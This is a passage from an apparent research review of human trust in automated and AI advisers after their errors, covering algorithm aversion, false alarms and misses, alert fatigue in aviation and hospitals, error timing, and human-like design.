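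The description of the "usual" method also gave people good reasons to keep it. The method had been used for ten years, 85% of the industry used it, and the whole system depended on it. A reader could sensibly take the first two facts as evidence that it worked, and the third as a sign that replacing it would be expensive. The studies therefore show that context can remove the penalty on algorithms, but they don't show that people were irrationally attached to the status quo.

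### Evidence that people punish machines more

Renier and colleagues also ran an experiment, which supports the idea that people react more harshly to machines, with one important exception. They analysed answers from 709 people who had read about John, a fictional man wrongly refused a job or a mortgage by either a person or an algorithm. On five-point scales, people found the algorithm's error less acceptable (2.59 against 2.81 for the person's) and were less forgiving (2.47 against 2.75). They were also more inclined to stop using the algorithm (3.38) than to fire the person (2.44).

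Blame was the exception, as people blamed the human more than the machine (3.81 against 3.38) and held the human more accountable. This fits the idea that blame presupposes someone who could have chosen to act otherwise. It also means that "punishing" a machine can refer to different reactions, and that a person can want to get rid of a system without thinking it was to blame.

The differences in acceptance and forgiveness are small. The difference in willingness to act is large, but firing someone takes away their livelihood and switching off software does not, so participants who judged the two errors identically could still give different answers. The experiment also offers little support for the perfect automation schema, because participants who read that the algorithm performed better than humans did not react significantly differently from those who read that it performed equally well.

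An experiment by Prahl and Van Swol (2017), described by Renier and colleagues, measured behaviour instead. Participants made 14 forecasts about running a hospital's operating theatres, such as how long surgery would take, with advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when it was badly wrong. After that, participants advised by the computer reduced their use of the advice more than those advised by a person. This comes closer to a fair test, since both groups received the same bad advice and neither adviser was the participant.

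### Evidence that they do not

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, gave people identical records of success and failure and varied only the supposed source. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, recruited 900 people, and analysed data from 810 after removing the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 records, each a row of eight successes and failures. One group believed the records came from AI models such as ChatGPT predicting share prices, another from people predicting them, and a third from rolls of dice. For each record, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

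A poor record did not hurt the AI more than the human, contrary to what would be expected if people punished machines more. People were 56 percentage points more likely to count on the AI after a mostly successful record than after a mostly unsuccessful one, compared with 61 points for human forecasters and 30 for dice. Each person's average reaction did not differ significantly between AI and human. In a regression on the individual decisions, people reacted slightly more strongly to the human's record and were slightly less willing to count on the human after mostly failures.

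The simple comparison is probably safer. The regression accounts for how much people vary in optimism, but not for how much they vary in their reaction to success, which can make a small difference look more certain than it is. Neither analysis shows any sign that people punished the AI more for its mistakes.

A later part of the same experiment looks more like algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether their final record would come from an AI or a human. Combining the groups' figures, about 82% of those who had seen dice chose the AI, as did 82% of those who had seen human forecasters, compared with only 57% of those who had seen the AI's records. Seeing the AI's record therefore made people less likely to choose the AI, but seeing the human's record had no similar effect on choosing a human.

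This could reflect different expectations more than different standards. By design, every source succeeded exactly half the time across the 24 records. That would disappoint someone who expected an AI to beat the market, but not someone who already thought people's predictions were no better than a coin toss. The human's popularity also had little room to fall, since only about 18% of the dice group chose a human in the first place. Some people may also have wanted to see something new.

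In a face-to-face experiment at Delft, a human's mistake cost more trust than a robot's. Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, had 40 people build figures from coloured blocks by following spoken instructions. For half of them the instructions came from a human-like robot called Navel, and for the other half from a person who followed the same script. The first round went well. In the second, the partner left a block out of the instructions and then admitted the mistake. (A third round tested whether an apology could restore trust.)

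| Average rating | Human partner, before → after the mistake | Robot partner, before → after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 5.94 → 4.63 | 4.75 → 4.42 |
| Competence | 6.32 → 4.31 | 6.19 → 4.39 |
| Goodwill | 5.39 → 5.22 | 3.36 → 4.54 |
| Willingness to rely on the partner | 6.10 → 4.35 | 4.71 → 4.34 |

Overall trust in the human fell by 1.31 points and trust in the robot by only 0.33. Ratings of competence, which the mistake most directly called into question, started at almost the same level for both and fell by similar amounts. Almost all of the difference came from the other two ratings, willingness to rely on the partner and goodwill. Participants were more willing to rely on the human at first, but after the mistake they were equally willing to rely on either partner. The robot's goodwill rating rose by more than a point, possibly because participants had just heard it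 take the blame.

The thesis therefore shows that a human can lose more trust than a machine, but mostly because participants trusted the human more to begin with. The study was also small. The participants were young people recruited through friends and acquaintances, and Guo assigned them to groups partly by availability. The robot sometimes failed to hear what people said, which may have lowered its ratings before the scripted mistake.

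### Mistakes that anyone can see

The results of these experiments may conflict partly because they involved different kinds of mistakes. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These put people off more than equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot. This held for a predictive model in an estimation task and for a large language model in a reasoning task.

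In both of those experiments, people avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. This suggests that people respond to what a mistake reveals about an adviser, whether the adviser is a person or an algorithm. Another of the experiments repeated an influential study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion in that study too. If so, some of the apparent prejudice against algorithms may have been a reaction to particular bad forecasts.

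Madhavan and Wiegmann had studied a similar effect in automated aids, under the name of easy errors. In experiments they published with Lacson in 2006, people searched for targets with an aid. Those whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, than those whose aid failed only on difficult ones. People naturally reason that an aid that misses targets they can see at a glance will also miss targets they can't find themselves.

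A small calculation shows why this can be sensible. Suppose that half of the models on the market are well built and half are badly built, and a buyer doesn't know which kind she has. Hard cases defeat both kinds fairly often, with an error rate of 30% for good models and 40% for bad ones. Easy cases separate them much better, with error rates of 1% and 10%. If she sees one error on a hard case, the chance that her model is a good one falls from 50% to

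$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.40} \approx 43\%.$$

If she sees one error on an easy case, it falls to

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.10} \approx 9\%.$$

The two errors may be equally large and equally harmful, but the error on the easy task is much stronger evidence. It may also be the only evidence available to an observer with little expertise, who can't recognise the subtler errors. That would explain why Müller-Trede and colleagues found that increasing people's expertise weakened the effect.

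The inference from failure on easy cases to failure on hard ones breaks down when cases that are easy for people are not easy for the machine. A person who can't add two small numbers probably can't do algebra, but a machine's abilities need not follow the same order. An aid may miss something obvious to its user and still outperform her on everything she finds difficult. Her loss of trust is then reasonable for easy cases but mistaken for the hard ones, which are the only ones she needs help with.

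### When losing trust is a bias

A larger loss of trust in a machine does not by itself show bias. The running count of successes and failures gives an example. Suppose a manager thinks that a model's forecasts are right 90% of the time and a colleague's 60%, and holds each belief as firmly as if she had already seen 20 forecasts. The model therefore starts with 18 successes and 2 failures, and the colleague with 12 and 8. She then watches each of them make ten forecasts, of which five are right. Her trust becomes

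$$\text{model: } \frac{18+5}{30} \approx 77\%, \qquad \text{colleague: } \frac{12+5}{30} \approx 57\%.$$

She gave every success and failure the same weight, but her trust in the model has fallen by 13 points and her trust in the colleague by 3, because the model fell further short of what she expected. The same effect could explain why the AI lost more trust than the human in the final choice of the Helsinki experiment, and why the human lost more than the robot at Delft.

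But high expectations can explain only part of the loss of trust. The manager in this example still trusts the model more, and should still use it. In Study 1, people switched to the worse forecaster, in many cases after seeing it do worse than the model. That decision cost them an average of 40 cents of a possible $1.78 bonus, more than a fifth.

Giving a machine's errors extra weight can still be justified if the machine will repeat them. A navigation app with a wrong map will send the driver down the same closed road tomorrow, whereas a passenger who misread a sign probably won't repeat the mistake. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the people in Study 1, who received no feedback during the ten paid forecasts and so had no chance to learn from their mistakes.

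## Warning systems that give false alarms or miss real dangers

A warning system can make two kinds of mistakes. A smoke detector, for example, can give a false alarm or miss a real fire. The running count of successes and failures doesn't distinguish between these mistakes, although they give the user different reasons for caution. A cook who has heard several false alarms may respond more slowly to the next alarm. If the detector has missed a fire, she has reason to check the kitchen even when it is silent.

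Designers can reduce missed dangers by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. A smoke detector that sounds at a lower density of smoke will catch more fires but give more false alarms. For safety-critical workplaces, designers usually choose the more sensitive setting to miss as few dangers as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and gives it as the reason almost all such workplaces have many false alarms.

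### Responding to alarms and resting on silence

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define *compliance* as the tendency to do what an alarm calls for, and *reliance* as the tendency to refrain from acting while no alarm sounds. Reliance in the usual sense would also cover obeying an alarm, so it is clearer to say that a person responds to an alarm or holds off acting when there is none.

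In principle, each mistake should affect only one of these behaviours. If a detector often gives false alarms but never misses a fire, its silence is still good evidence that there is no fire.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people behave this way in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), the technical report of a study they published in 2007. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a moving target under control while also pressing a key whenever a gauge left its safe range, and told them that both tasks mattered equally. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them.

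One group of students had no help, and the other three groups each had an automated aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect, one gave 32 false alarms, and one missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| Average result | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
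| Seconds to report a failure that the aid had announced | 0.91 (no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Skill at telling failures from safe readings (*d′*, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Steering error before any failure or alarm | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

(The original prints 98 for no aid and 131 for the perfect aid, but it also says that the perfect aid seemed to improve steering, so the table reverses them.)

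The two faulty aids were equally informative. The first missed no failures, but when it sounded, the gauge had failed in 40 of 72 cases (56%). The second gave no false alarms, but when it stayed silent, the gauge was working in 56% of cases.

As expected, students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid, but they steered worse, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. The extra checking let them catch 95% of the failures that the aid missed.

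False alarms harmed both how students responded to alarms and how they behaved when no alarm had sounded. Students who received false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid, and longer than those with no aid. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge first rather than ignoring the aid. They also steered badly before any alarm sounded, when they could safely have left the gauge alone, but the difference in steering between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant.

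Dixon and colleagues suggest that the many alarms may have distracted the students. False alarms may also be easier to notice than misses and, like other obvious errors, make people think the whole system is bad. A third possibility is that students looked at the gauge early so that they could judge the next alarm faster. The researchers doubt this because the students were slower. But this aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so students had good reason to look ahead even if they completely trusted its silence. Few real alarms are so frequent, so false alarms may do less harm to people's reliance on silence outside the laboratory. Each group also had only eight students.

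### Which mistake costs more trust

The gauge experiment measured what people did, and their trust may not follow the same pattern. Reviews of the evidence disagree about whether false alarms or misses reduce trust more. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that false alarms have often harmed performance and trust more than misses. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* summarises the research as showing that misses typically reduce trust more.

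Differences in the consequences of misses and false alarms may explain some of this disagreement. If a train's detector misses a person on the track, the person may die, whereas a false alarm may only delay the train. In a pharmacy, a patient can get the wrong pill if the system misses an error, while a false alarm only makes the pharmacist check again. With the students' gauge, neither kind of error was more serious than the other.

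People may even welcome a false alarm as a sign that the system is monitoring for danger. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), trust fell within ten seconds of 25% of false alarms but rose after 19%. Trust fell more in scenarios without an alarm than in scenarios with one.

### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect occurs when repeated false alarms make people ignore a true one or respond to it late. Some accounts of aircraft collisions partly blame this effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for it in recordings of real work. They examined 495 conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres.

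Controllers in the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers there responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A conference paper on the same research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also reports that facilities with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

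*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, helps to explain these results. It analyzes 607 conflict alerts. Controllers handling aircraft between airports did not respond to 62% of their alerts, yet no operational error followed any of the unanswered ones. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. The researchers estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which were technically valid but gave the controller no useful information. Leaving such an alert unanswered is not a cry-wolf effect if the controller has already dealt with the problem.

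Watching aircraft is the controllers' main job, so they can often see a conflict coming without the alert, whereas the students needed their aid to free their attention for steering. This difference probably matters a great deal. Wickens and colleagues' data fit this explanation, because controllers relied more on the absence of an alert when a conflict was hard to visualise. Controllers are also trained and responsible for people's lives, and their rules require them to evaluate every alert without delay.

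However, the field studies can't rule out a cry-wolf effect. The centres differed in other ways besides their false alerts. And although a few hundred alerts went unanswered without an error, that is too small a sample to rule out a disaster in one of every thousand unanswered alerts.

Some air traffic controllers silence an unreliable alarm. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in part of West Africa's airspace were false. In 229 cases, the system had plotted one aircraft twice and warned of a conflict between the two copies. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, while 27% simply suppressed it. No incidents occurred during the eleven-month study, but only two alerts were true, and the controllers had other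 alarms that worked well.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

A very accurate detector can still give mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 99% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 safe cases, which makes 1,998 false alarms, or about 20 for every true one. The chance that any given alarm is true is

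$$\frac{99}{99+1{,}998} \approx 4.7\%.$$

A user who thinks an alarm from this detector has about a 5% chance of being true is well calibrated. When there is no alarm, she should be almost certain that there is no danger, since only one of the 97,903 unflagged cases is dangerous. A single rating of her trust in "the system" can't capture both beliefs. Because the detector is right in 98% of all cases, a low rating could look like a bias against machines even if she was thinking of its alarms and judging them accurately.

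An alarm can be worth checking even if people have little trust in it. When this alarm sounds, the chance that there is real danger is 4.7%, up from 0.1%, so someone who checks every alarm will find a real danger about once in 21 checks. Checking every alarm is well worth it if the danger is a fire and each check takes a minute, but it may not be if the danger is minor and each check takes an hour. A person asked to approve hundreds of mostly harmless requests from an AI agent has a similar choice about whether to check each one.

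Hospital warning systems for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can give false alarms and miss real cases. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a widely used model made by Epic, a supplier of electronic medical records. They used records of 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12% of the others, or six false alerts for each true one.

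The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so staff could see several alerts for one patient. When the researchers instead checked the scores hourly and counted an alert as true if sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for each true one. Staff did not see the alerts during the study, so it measured the alerts they would have received, not how they reacted to them.

Muting the alerts can make the predictions less accurate. Tuttle and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one. The model's ability to tell which patients would develop sepsis fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers say this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alerts early on, and the rule then hides the alerts that matter.

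### How staff cope with too many alerts

Many hospital staff find alerts more of a burden than a help. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some staff turned alarms off, and some ignored them, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse.

A count of ignored alerts doesn't show how many were mistakes. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a nurse may override an alert because it duplicates another or because she knows of an exception. To judge whether her distrust is accurate, a hospital needs to know what happened to the patients whose alerts she overrode. In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said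 they felt no fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A hospital that measured only fatigue could wrongly conclude that its alerts were working well.

Computer security teams also receive large numbers of false alerts. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming for the most severe, and relying too much on the severity scores their tools assign. Skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. False alarms can therefore lead to overtrust as well as distrust, because analysts without time to check every alert have to trust something else to choose which ones to check. AI can do some of this screening, but it can also pass on false alerts or filter out real attacks, which a person may then never see.

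### Early and late failures

The running count does not account for when a failure happens. Lee and Moray's time-series model predicts that a recent failure reduces trust more than an older one, and Lee and See's review suggests that early failures do lasting harm to trust.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested the effect of an error's timing with 364 people. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, either first, last or at a random point. At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

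Trust was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe mistake at the end, compared with 3.35 after a minor mistake at the end. In the military scenario, a severe final mistake left trust significantly lower than no mistake or a minor one. The social media scenario produced no significant differences of this kind. The evidence that timing itself matters is weaker. Trust averaged 3.11 after an early mistake and 3.01 after a late one, with severe and minor mistakes combined, and the researchers list no significant difference between a severe mistake at the start and one at the end.

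Earlier robot experiments also produced conflicting results. Freel and colleagues cite one in which late failures reduced trust more and another in which severe early errors did.

The findings may conflict partly because of when researchers measure trust. If people answer a single questionnaire at the end, a late failure is still recent, but they have had time to recover from an early one. In everyday use, an early failure may do more harm because people can abandon the system before they see it succeed.

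How errors affect trust also depends on the user's knowledge of the subject. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), people reviewed an image classifier that made its errors either at the beginning or at the end, with the same overall accuracy. Experts who saw the errors first formed a bad impression and trusted the classifier less throughout, while experts who saw correct results first adjusted their trust as they went along. Novices relied on the classifier too much because they lacked the knowledge to spot its errors.

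The timing of an error may also matter less when people have more control over how they use a system's output. *When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two experiments in which the effect of a large error on people's use of a predictive algorithm depended on whether the error came early or late. When people had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing no longer had a significant effect.

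## Advisers with a human face or voice

Designers give some automated advisers a name, a face or a human voice, partly in the hope that people will trust them more. *Anthropomorphism* can refer to these features or to the human qualities that people see in a machine, and one can occur without the other. For example, a navigation app can have a warm voice, and a driver may still think of it as a talking map.

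Human-likeness might change the effect of a failure in three ways. People may forgive a human-like machine more readily, in which case human-likeness would moderate the loss of trust. People may also trust a machine with a human voice because the voice makes it seem to have a mind, in which case the apparent mind would mediate the voice's effect on trust. Finally, human-like features may raise expectations, so that a failure disappoints people more.

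All three could happen at once, and they are hard to tell apart. In the running count, suppose a driver starts with 7 good routes and 3 bad ones for a plain app, but a friendly voice raises her starting count for another app to 9 good and 1 bad. After each app gives her five good and five bad routes, her trust falls from 0.70 to 0.60 in the plain app and from 0.90 to 0.70 in the talking one. The fall is larger for the talking app because she expected more of it, as with the manager who expected more of a model than of a colleague.

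Suppose the voice also makes her more forgiving, so that each failure counts half as much. Her trust in the talking app then ends at 14/17.5, or 0.80, a fall of 10 points. Her trust in the plain app fell by the same amount, so an experimenter who looked only at the size of the fall would conclude that the voice made no difference. Both apps were right half the time, so her opinion of the plain app is the most accurate of the three.

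### A self-driving car with a name

*The mind in the machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) is the best-known evidence that a human voice raises trust. Participants in a simulator either drove an ordinary car, rode in a self-driving car, or rode in a self-driving car with a name, a sex and a human voice. General Motors paid for the research. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says carmakers were less worried about building self-driving cars than about whether people would hand over control to them.

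The simulation included a crash. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*, people in the car with human features trusted it more, had a calmer heart rate during the crash and blamed the car less for it.

The researchers propose that a name and voice raise trust, even though they don't improve the car's steering, because they make the car seem to have a mind, and people expect something with a mind to do its job competently. According to MindBlog (2014), which reprints the paper's main points, people who saw more human qualities in the car also trusted it more, which fits this explanation. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between cars, because the researchers decided which car each person rode in but not how human it seemed to them. Someone who already trusted the car may have described it as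 more human.

The lower blame is also not evidence of forgiveness, because the researchers had programmed an unavoidable collision, so the car had not made a mistake. The experiment shows that human features can raise trust and protect a machine from blame it doesn't deserve, but not that people would trust the car more after it had caused a crash.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, ran an experiment in which 1,256 people used an AI financial adviser with more or less human-like designs. Overall, people who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more and, through that trust, saw its advice as less risky to follow. Among people who knew a lot about finance, however, a more human-like adviser was associated with a greater sense of risk.

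Reani and colleagues based this analysis on how human the adviser seemed to each person, so it has the same weakness as the analysis of the car. The result is worrying if it holds, because a friendly manner is no evidence that an investment is safe, and the people it reassured were those least able to check the advice.

### Trust that holds up while advice gets worse

The car experiment raised trust before anything went wrong. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) tested whether human-likeness protects trust after a failure. In its three experiments, the adviser was a computer, an avatar (a human-like figure on a screen) or a human, and became less reliable step by step.

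The experiments addressed a disagreement between two theories. According to one, people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other. According to the other, people judge machines differently, for instance by expecting them to be nearly perfect. De Visser and colleagues suggested that both could be right, depending on how human the machine seemed.

Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less as the advice got worse, an effect called *trust resilience*. The advantage was larger when participants faced more uncertainty. It largely disappeared when every adviser tried to repair trust in a human-like way after its mistakes.

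The advice here was getting worse, so well-calibrated trust should have fallen too. Resilient trust makes sense if the failures are temporary, or if people would otherwise lose more trust than the failures warrant. But if the adviser has become permanently worse, resilience is overtrust. The effect of uncertainty adds to the concern. People who can't easily tell whether advice is right have little to go on besides their impression of the adviser, so that impression may affect their trust more when mistakes are hardest to notice.

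A replication found little sign of the effect. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. For each word, participants made a guess, received a recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The recommendations were always right at first, then right 67.5% of the time, then 50%, then never. Trust fell differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that it held up for any of them.

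Unlike in a simple comparison between a person and a computer, every participant worked with all four advisers and could compare them directly, which may matter. If the researchers divided the words evenly, each participant saw only six words from each adviser at each level of reliability, which is little time for trust to settle. The replication could therefore have missed a small benefit, but it makes a large and dependable one less likely.

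Other evidence also suggests that the effect is small or unreliable. In a virtual-reality experiment, *The Impact of Anthropomorphic Cues and Explanations on Trust* (2024), participants rated their trust before a robot let them down, just afterwards and at the end. They saw the robot with a human-like style of communication as more human than the machine-like one, but the style had no significant effect on how their trust developed. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found that participants trusted the most human-like of several virtual robots only modestly more than the least human-like.

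An older meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues pooled 25 studies of computer interfaces with human-like faces. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) report that having a face explained about 2% of the variation in people's attitudes and about 2% in their behaviour. More realistic faces improved attitudes slightly but made no difference to behaviour. Later results have been mixed. In one experiment, a photograph of a young female doctor made young people trust a medical app more but had no such effect on older people.

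A small average effect can still be harmful if it raises trust in unreliable systems. In experiments for her doctoral thesis, *Human or Machine?*, Bailey (2025) found that human-like design could raise trust in an AI teammate, but that the effect depended on how reliable the teammate was. She warns that people may overtrust an unreliable AI that has human-like features.

### Errors by an expressive robot

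People might find a mistake easier to forgive if they understand how it happened, especially if a person could have made the same one. Roesler, Onnasch and Majer tested this in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust* (2020) with an industrial robot that had either a human-like or a technical design. Participants first saw the robot work properly and then make a mistake that was either understandable or baffling. Trust rose while the robot worked and fell after either kind of mistake.

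People thought the human-like robot was less reliable, which surprised the researchers. Disappointed expectations probably do not explain this, because participants did not see the human-like design as more human than the technical one. Human features may seem out of place on factory machinery. Carter and colleagues mention another industrial robot whose face people found distracting and which they trusted less.

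In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a sociable robot behaves badly. Fifty men each talked face to face with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" with half of the men, and stayed motionless with the other half.

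Each man met the robot Pepper three times in a session of about two and a half hours. Each meeting began with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or superpowers. The man then imagined being stranded on an island and chose the most useful of three objects. Pepper argued for one he had not chosen. He also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could then change his ranking.

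The robot Pepper behaved well in its first two meetings with each man. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and defended its choices with bad logic. The researchers measured trust with questionnaires and recorded how often each man changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that Pepper's influence score fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

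Much of that fall is reasonable, since people shouldn't change their minds because of a bad argument. Trust fell whether Pepper gestured or stayed still.

It is less clear that gestures made the loss worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. But Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), four members of the research team, make a narrower claim in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, despite its title. They write that errors damaged trust and influence with both versions of the robot, and that the difference expressiveness made was in how people's brains handled the errors.

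The evidence for this came from a forehead sensor and saliva samples. When the expressive robot misbehaved, activity increased in two regions at the front of the brain. One helps people notice when someone breaks a rule, and the other helps them work out what someone intends. The two regions also began to work together more closely, which predicted higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding. Higher oxytocin in turn predicted that the men would trust the robot less and be less influenced by it. The researchers did not find this sequence in the men who met the motionless robot.

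They take this to mean that people treat a motionless robot's error as a technical fault but an expressive robot's error as bad manners. That is plausible and fits the idea that human-like behaviour raises expectations. But the chain shows which people within one group lost more trust, not how much more trust that group lost than the other. With about 25 men in each group, a pattern can also appear in only one group by chance, and the researchers describe these analyses as exploratory.

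All the participants were young men, and the errors always came in the third meeting, after the men had been talking to a robot for a long time. Additional analyses by Topoglu and colleagues, in which the order varied, gave small but consistent support to the main pattern. All the errors were social, so the study can't show whether gestures would matter if Pepper dropped a box or gave a wrong diagnosis.

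An earlier experiment with a robot called BERT2 had the opposite result. In Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016), the student who ran it reports that people were likely to trust an expressive, communicative robot more, even if it made mistakes. Some may have lied to it to avoid hurting its feelings. The two results need not conflict, because Pepper's errors were social. A friendly manner may help a robot that is clumsy but considerate and do little for one that keeps interrupting.

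### One voice for four rooms

When a machine has several parts, a failure in one of them may affect trust in the others. A driver whose cruise control fails may also stop trusting the car's lane-keeping, even if the lane-keeping works perfectly. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, call this *system-wide trust*, and they call it *component-specific trust* when a person judges each part separately.

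Earlier studies differ on whether distrust of one component spreads to others. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, trust in one part could change without affecting trust in the rest. But in later experiments with aircraft gauges, one faulty aid also lowered trust in the reliable ones, though by less. People then checked the reliable aids more than they needed to and did the task worse. Feedback on each component's performance did not fully prevent this, and giving four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes didn't either.

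Lopez and colleagues tried giving each component its own voice. In their experiment, 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. They could move a slider or have a voice assistant set the lights, and the assistant then announced whether it had succeeded. Half of the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had one for each room, each with its own name and female voice. Everything worked for the first 12 rounds. For the next 48, voice control failed 40% of the time in the living room and never in the other rooms.

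| Average trust (0 to 100) | One voice, before → after | Four voices, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (became faulty) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 |
| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 |

With four voices, only trust in the living room fell significantly, as the researchers had predicted. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms also changed, but it rose by about 20 points.

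Lopez and colleagues still regard this as system-wide trust, because people changed their opinion of three components whose reliability had stayed the same. The faulty living room may have made the other rooms look good by comparison. Or people may still have been learning how good the other rooms were. They had left each room to an assistant in only about a third of the first 12 rounds, so they had heard it succeed there about four times. That would explain why trust began below 50 even though every light worked.

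The researchers doubt that differences in experience explain the result, because the number of voices did not significantly affect how students' use of the different rooms changed. But in the second phase, students with one voice left the three reliable rooms to the assistant 51% of the time on average, compared with 35% for students with four voices. Over 48 rounds, that is about 24 successes per room compared with 17, so the students with one voice had more reason to trust those rooms.

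People who heard one voice also judged the three reliable rooms more accurately. The lights in those rooms never failed, and average trust in them was 65 with one voice and 42 with four. Separate voices kept the living room's failures from affecting opinions of the other rooms, but did not make those opinions accurate.

### A voice that carries information

A separate voice for each room helps the user know which component is acting, but not whether it is about to make a mistake. Carter and colleagues tested a voice that sounded like a person and also indicated doubt. They recruited 98 students to identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope, and analysed the results of 93. The students decided whether each ship was a warship or a merchant vessel and which of eight directions it was heading in. An aid called SAM gave its own answer, which they could accept or replace.

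SAM was right about exactly half of the 96 ships. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. It was right about 67% of nearby ships and 33% of distant ones, so in haze it must therefore have been right about every nearby ship and wrong about every distant one. A student who worked this out could have predicted all of SAM's errors from the weather and the distance alone. The researchers had warned everyone that SAM struggled in haze and fog, especially at long range.

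The students saw SAM pictured either as a humanoid robot, which an online panel had picked from ten as looking the most competent and trustworthy, or as a camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They also heard one of three versions of a man's voice. The pitch was flat in the first and rose and fell at random in the second. In the third, it fell on the parts of the answer that were right and rose, as in a question, on the part that was wrong. Students who heard the third version practised telling the two tones apart.

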